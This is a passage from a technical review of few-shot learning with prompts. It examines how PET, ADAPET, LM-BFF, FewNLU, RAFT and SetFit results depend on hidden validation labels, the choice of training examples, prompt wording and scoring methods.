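Training settings were no easier to choose. Perez and colleagues considered 16 combinations of when to stop training and how many words to hide for ADAPET, the variant of PET that drops the unlabelled text. They trained it on four sets of 32 examples per SuperGLUE task, always with the first template. The table shows average scores on the development sets.

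| How the settings were chosen | Average |
|---|---|
| Worst combination | 69.4 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 |
| Minimum description length | 73.4 |
| Average of all combinations | 73.9 |
| Best combination | 77.2 |

Choosing among the 16 combinations with the training examples did no better than choosing at random. ADAPET also scored below PET's reported 74.1 and iPET's 76.8 when the combination was chosen this way, so the apparent progress from PET to ADAPET may have come from using the development set. The gap to the best combination is somewhat overstated, though, because that combination was picked and scored on the same data, and the best of 16 noisy results is partly luck.

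### The labels behind the main results

Perez and colleagues recommend counting every example that influenced a decision, including the choice of model. By that rule, almost all of the well-known results used more examples than their headline number.

| Method | Training examples | Other labels that shaped the result |
|---|---|---|
| PET on SuperGLUE | 32 per task | Full training sets, through the choice of ALBERT; experiments on Yelp, through the settings |
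| ADAPET | 32 per task | The full development set of each task |
| LM-BFF | 16 per class | 16 more per class; pilot experiments on SST-2 and SNLI |
| GPT-3 on SuperGLUE | 32 per task, in the input | Validation examples for trying out phrasings |

PET's record is the cleanest of the four. Schick and Schütze used no development set in the original experiments. They wrote templates that "intuitively make sense" and took most settings from earlier work, though they chose the weight of the word-prediction loss on Yelp. They kept the same settings for SuperGLUE. They do not say how they arrived at their templates or whether they tried and dropped others.

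Other researchers doubted that anyone could design such a method without validation data. Tam and colleagues justified their own use of the development sets by saying that PET "presumably" had used them too, which contradicts PET's developers' account. The choice of ALBERT for PET did depend on many more labels, and it raised the score by eight points over RoBERTa.

Tam and colleagues used the full development sets to choose ADAPET's template, its checkpoint and the share of words to hide. The hidden test set protects the final scores from direct overfitting, but they still used the development labels to make these choices.

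Gao and colleagues state that their development set is as large as their training set, so their results for 16 examples per class use 32. On SNLI, which has three classes, that makes 96 labeled examples. They also measured how much a development set helps, using RoBERTa-large with handwritten prompts. The table shows accuracy, or F1 for MRPC.

| Development set | Method | SST-2 | SNLI | TREC | MRPC |
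|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PET's settings) | New output layer | 79.5 | 49.2 | 83.9 | 77.8 |
| None (PET's settings) | Prompt | 92.1 | 75.3 | 84.8 | 70.2 |
| Same size as training set | New output layer | 81.4 | 48.4 | 88.8 | 76.6 |
| Same size as training set | Prompt | 92.7 | 77.2 | 84.8 | 74.5 |
| Ten times as large | New output layer | 83.5 | 52.0 | 89.4 | 79.6 |
| Ten times as large | Prompt | 93.0 | 79.7 | 89.3 | 80.9 |

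On MRPC, which method scores higher depends on the size of the development set. The prompt trails by almost eight points with no development set and leads by one point with 160 development examples per class. At every development set size, the prompt leads by 26 to 29 points on SNLI and by 9 to 13 on SST-2. Hidden tuning therefore does not explain the large gains on entailment and sentiment, but it could easily explain the small differences between methods.

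LM-BFF also relied indirectly on labels from other datasets, because the version of T5 that generated its templates had been trained on labelled data from downstream tasks. Gao and colleagues compared these templates with those from a version without that training and found no significant difference.

### Three training sets

Even when all labeled examples are counted, a result can depend on which ones are in the training set. Schick and Schütze drew two more random sets of 32 examples for three SuperGLUE tasks and trained ALBERT on each, using an ensemble of prompt-trained models with no final classifier.

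| Training set | CB (accuracy / F1) | RTE | MultiRC (all answers right / F1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.9 / 76.2 | 66.4 | 38.9 / 76.2 | 68.0 |
| Second | 82.1 / 57.4 | 61.4 | 39.2 / 77.9 | 63.2 |
| Third | 87.5 / 84.0 | 61.4 | 34.7 / 76.3 | 67.6 |
| GPT-3, in context | 82.1 / 57.2 | 72.9 | 32.5 / 74.8 | 65.4 |

PET beat GPT-3 with two of the three sets and lost with the other. Its mean over the three is 66.3, a lead of 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.5. The comparison on these tasks was therefore a draw, and a different random seed could have put PET behind in the published results.

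The choice of examples seems to matter less for GPT-3. Its developers told Schick and Schütze so, and they suspect this is because GPT-3 learns less from its examples.

Schick and Schütze concluded that everyone should use the same 32 examples, and published theirs. Gao and colleagues preferred to draw five training sets and report the average and spread of the scores. A shared set makes two methods comparable, but one may win because it happens to suit those 32 examples. Averaging over several sets gives a better idea of how a method would do on someone else's examples.

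### Every method under the same rules

In *FewNLU*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) retested the main methods with the same number of labelled examples, 64 for each SuperGLUE task except ReCoRD. They split these at random into 32 for training and 32 for validation, repeated this four times, and kept the settings, including the template, with the best average validation score.

This procedure predicted test performance better than cross-validation did. Across settings, the rank correlation between validation and test scores was 0.72, compared with 0.44 for cross-validation, which validates on only 16 examples at a time. The procedure improved the final score only slightly. With PET and DeBERTa, the test average was 79.0, compared with 78.7 for cross-validation.

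| Method | ALBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| New output layer | 53.7 | 60.1 |
| PET, without unlabelled text | 70.7 | 79.0 |
| ADAPET | 74.4 | 79.0 |
| P-tuning | 71.8 | 79.5 |

The table gives the average test score over the seven tasks and is the best single piece of evidence on the fourth premise. When every method had 64 labels, the prompt-based methods beat a new output layer by 17 to 21 points. The ranking among the prompt-based methods is much less certain, since ADAPET led PET by almost four points with ALBERT but not at all with DeBERTa.

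Several published scores also fell when retested. P-tuning's 76.5% on RTE, its most impressive few-shot result, fell to 63.3%. PET's 95.0% on COPA fell to 81.8%, though the retested version lacked the original's group of models and final classifier. Other scores held up or rose, including PET's on RTE, which went from 69.8% to 72.8%.

ALBERT with PET scored 53.9% on WiC, close to guessing, but DeBERTa reached 67.2% with the same 64 labels, which showed that the task was learnable.

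Zheng and colleagues also tried every combination of the methods and reported the best one for each task. These came within about three points of RoBERTa trained on the full datasets. The best combination varies by task, so someone with 64 labels would still have to find the right one for theirs.

### Combining templates instead of choosing one

The experiments on prompt selection showed that a few labels are not enough to identify the best prompt. PET had always avoided the need to choose one, and *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (Schick and Schütze, 2021) tested whether this approach works without held-out data.

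They excluded SuperGLUE because they considered it too unlike real applications, and instead used AG's News, Yelp and Yahoo Questions, with 10 or 100 labelled examples and five random training sets. For each task, they wrote 23 templates of four kinds: null templates with only a mask, templates that add punctuation, short phrases of about three words, and questions followed by "Answer:" and the mask. They fine-tuned one small RoBERTa model per template, then used 1,000 unlabelled texts to distil these models into a final classifier.

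On every task and at both sizes, question templates did best, followed by short phrases, then punctuation, and null templates were clearly worst. With few exceptions, this order also held for BERT, ALBERT and larger models. PET did better than even the best single template, which nobody could have identified in advance.

That order conflicts with the finding of Logan and colleagues that null prompts keep most of the gain. Training may explain part of the difference, because Schick and Schütze trained each model for only 100 steps with fixed settings, whereas Logan and colleagues chose their settings by cross-validation. A lightly trained model stays closer to its pre-trained state, where the prompt's wording matters more. Schick and Schütze's tasks also have four to ten classes, and a hint about what belongs in the blank is more useful there than in a two-way choice.

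PET was also robust to bad prompts. Schick and Schütze started with three good prompts and added others made of random words with random label words. Accuracy barely changed, even when the random prompts outnumbered the good ones. With random prompts alone, accuracy was much lower, except on AG's News with 100 examples. Four good templates did almost as well as 23.

Two of the precautions need no extra labels. First, a run has failed if the model fits less than half of its training examples or predicts the same class for every text, and it can be restarted with a new seed. Second, GPT-2 can write unlabelled texts if none are available. With generated texts, accuracy stayed within a point of the original in all but one case.

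These experiments led to the advice to use questions, four templates and a learning rate of 0.00001. That advice is based on test scores from three tasks with plenty of labels, so applying it to a new task is what Perez and colleagues call multi-distribution few-shot learning. Using it is reasonable because it requires no extra labels from the next user, but the method was developed with far more than 10 labels.

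### RAFT

A benchmark can enforce the rules by withholding the extra labels. *RAFT* (2021) collects 11 real classification tasks, such as spotting reports of adverse drug effects or sorting bank customers' queries into 77 categories. Each task comes with 50 labelled examples in total, drawn at random, and the instructions for human annotators. There is no validation set, and the organisers keep the test labels private. People are willing to label about 50 examples for a task with a few thousand texts, judging by users of Elicit, a research tool with a text classifier.

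Schick and Schütze turned the annotators' instructions into questions, wrote four prompts per task and trained ALBERT with PET. Average F1 across the tasks was 69.6 for PET, 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for non-expert crowdworkers. On seven tasks PET matched or beat the crowdworkers, or trailed them by at most 1.4 points. On the other four it trailed by 5 to 24 points, with the largest gap on hate speech in tweets (48.3 against 72.2).

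The bank queries were the hardest case for the method, because 50 examples leave at least 27 of the 77 classes with no examples. Schick and Schütze instead trained the model to answer "true" or "false" to whether a given class was correct for a given query. They then used an iPET-style second round to find likely examples of the missing classes. PET scored 59.3, and the people scored 60.7.

On one of the seven tasks, choosing which papers to include in a systematic review, the comparison with people is weaker than it sounds. All but one of the 50 training examples had the same label, and the people did worse than a rule that always gives the most common answer. RAFT's rules also allow systems to train on the unlabelled test texts, and PET did.

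### A rival without prompts

RAFT later provided a test of whether a strong few-shot method needs a prompt. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues, 2022) introduced SetFit, which starts from a sentence transformer, a network that already maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors.

SetFit first pairs the labelled examples and trains the network to give similar vectors to texts of the same class and dissimilar vectors to texts of different classes. Sixteen examples yield 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs, so the network has far more to learn from than 16 labels. A simple classifier, logistic regression, then learns to separate the classes using these vectors. SetFit uses no templates or label words.

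| System on RAFT, September 2022 | Parameters | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| T-Few (trains a few added weights in T0) | 11 billion | 75.8 |
| Crowdsourced people | – | 73.5 |
| SetFit, large version | 355 million | 71.3 |
| PET | 235 million | 69.6 |
| SetFit, smaller version | 110 million | 66.9 |
| GPT-3, in context | 175 billion | 62.7 |

SetFit and PET score so closely that which one is ahead depends on the size of the base model. In a separate comparison with eight examples per class, SetFit averaged 62.3 over five datasets, against 58.3 for ADAPET and 43.0 for a model with a new output layer. But SetFit's whole lead over ADAPET comes from one dataset of Amazon reviews, where it scored 40.3 and ADAPET scored 19.4, and the two are practically level on the other four.

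Prompts are one way to apply pre-trained knowledge when there are few labels, and SetFit works as well on sentiment and topic tasks. The datasets did not include entailment, where prompts helped most. SetFit's settings were chosen on development datasets separate from the test datasets. Its sentence transformer had already learned about similarity before being trained on any task, an advantage the ordinary classifier lacked.

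### What a low score says about a model

A few-shot score depends on the model, the prompt, the examples, the training method and the way answers are scored. XLNet, for instance, did well on CB after training on 32 examples but poorly with the same examples in its input, so a researcher who had run only the second test would have thought it incapable of the task. A low score may reflect poor elicitation, which is evaluators' term for getting a model to show what it can do.

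Tuning a prompt on 300 additional labeled examples invalidates a test of how well a method learns from 32. But tuning is part of a proper test of what a model can do at all, provided that the tuning examples are separate from the test examples and every model gets the same tuning effort.

Leaderboards often test each model with one fixed prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compares five prompting methods on HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks. The best prompt raised average accuracy by 6% across six models and changed the ranking on five of seven benchmarks. On three of them, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters slightly overtook Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. Some models gain more than others, so applying the same correction to every model would not fix the ranking.

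Changing a question's format without changing its meaning can also change how models rank. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), seven models answered multiple-choice questions about images in 48 equivalent formats. On one dataset, LLaVA-OV ranged from first place to near the bottom, while on another the ranking was fairly stable. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds a similar effect when an AI model grades the others. Across five paraphrases of the grading prompt, GPT-4o ranked between first and third on one task, and Qwen3.6-Plus between first and fourth.

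Developers could exploit the choice of prompt to improve a model's ranking. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studies embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison, on a leaderboard that lets contributors set their own prompts. If one model got its best prompt and its rivals got their worst ones, any model in the study could rank first, even the one that normally came last. In a less extreme case, where the rivals kept their default prompts, a model in fifth place rose to third.

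A prompt that works well for one model may not work well for another. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that when models train with a single template per dataset, the best template is the same across models on only about 30% of datasets.

How much prompt wording affects a ranking depends on how far apart the models' scores are. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with several prompts. A model's overall score typically moved by 0.034 between prompts, while the best and worst models differed by 0.242. Individual models still moved by up to seven places, because many in the middle of the table had nearly the same score. In such a test, prompt wording can easily change the order of the middle models but rarely makes a weak model look strong.

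Part of the apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 wordings and scored the answers in two ways. The traditional method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities of the permitted answers, much as PET compares its label words. The other method lets the model answer freely and has another model check the answer against the correct one.

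On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the traditional method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the AI judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of four open models under different wordings from 0.30 to 0.92. People who checked 600 answers per dataset largely agreed with the judge.

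The wording still affected the models' answers, however. On very hard science questions, the people found that a model was consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 wordings on only 52% of the questions. Changing the wording changed which questions the model got wrong, while its average score stayed nearly the same. Even with the judge, the ranking of the four open models on that dataset remained unstable, at a correlation of 0.50.

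A scoring error can also create an apparent prompt effect. The first version of *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026), a study of how well AI models read numbers off charts, reported in May 2026 that a more detailed prompt improved results by one to three points. For 427 of the 529 charts, the scoring program had compared the answers with the years on the axis instead of the plotted values. Scored correctly, the detailed prompt changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's result by −0.5 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by −0.4, both too small to distinguish from zero. Each prompt was run only once, so a gain of up to about a point for Haiku remains possible.
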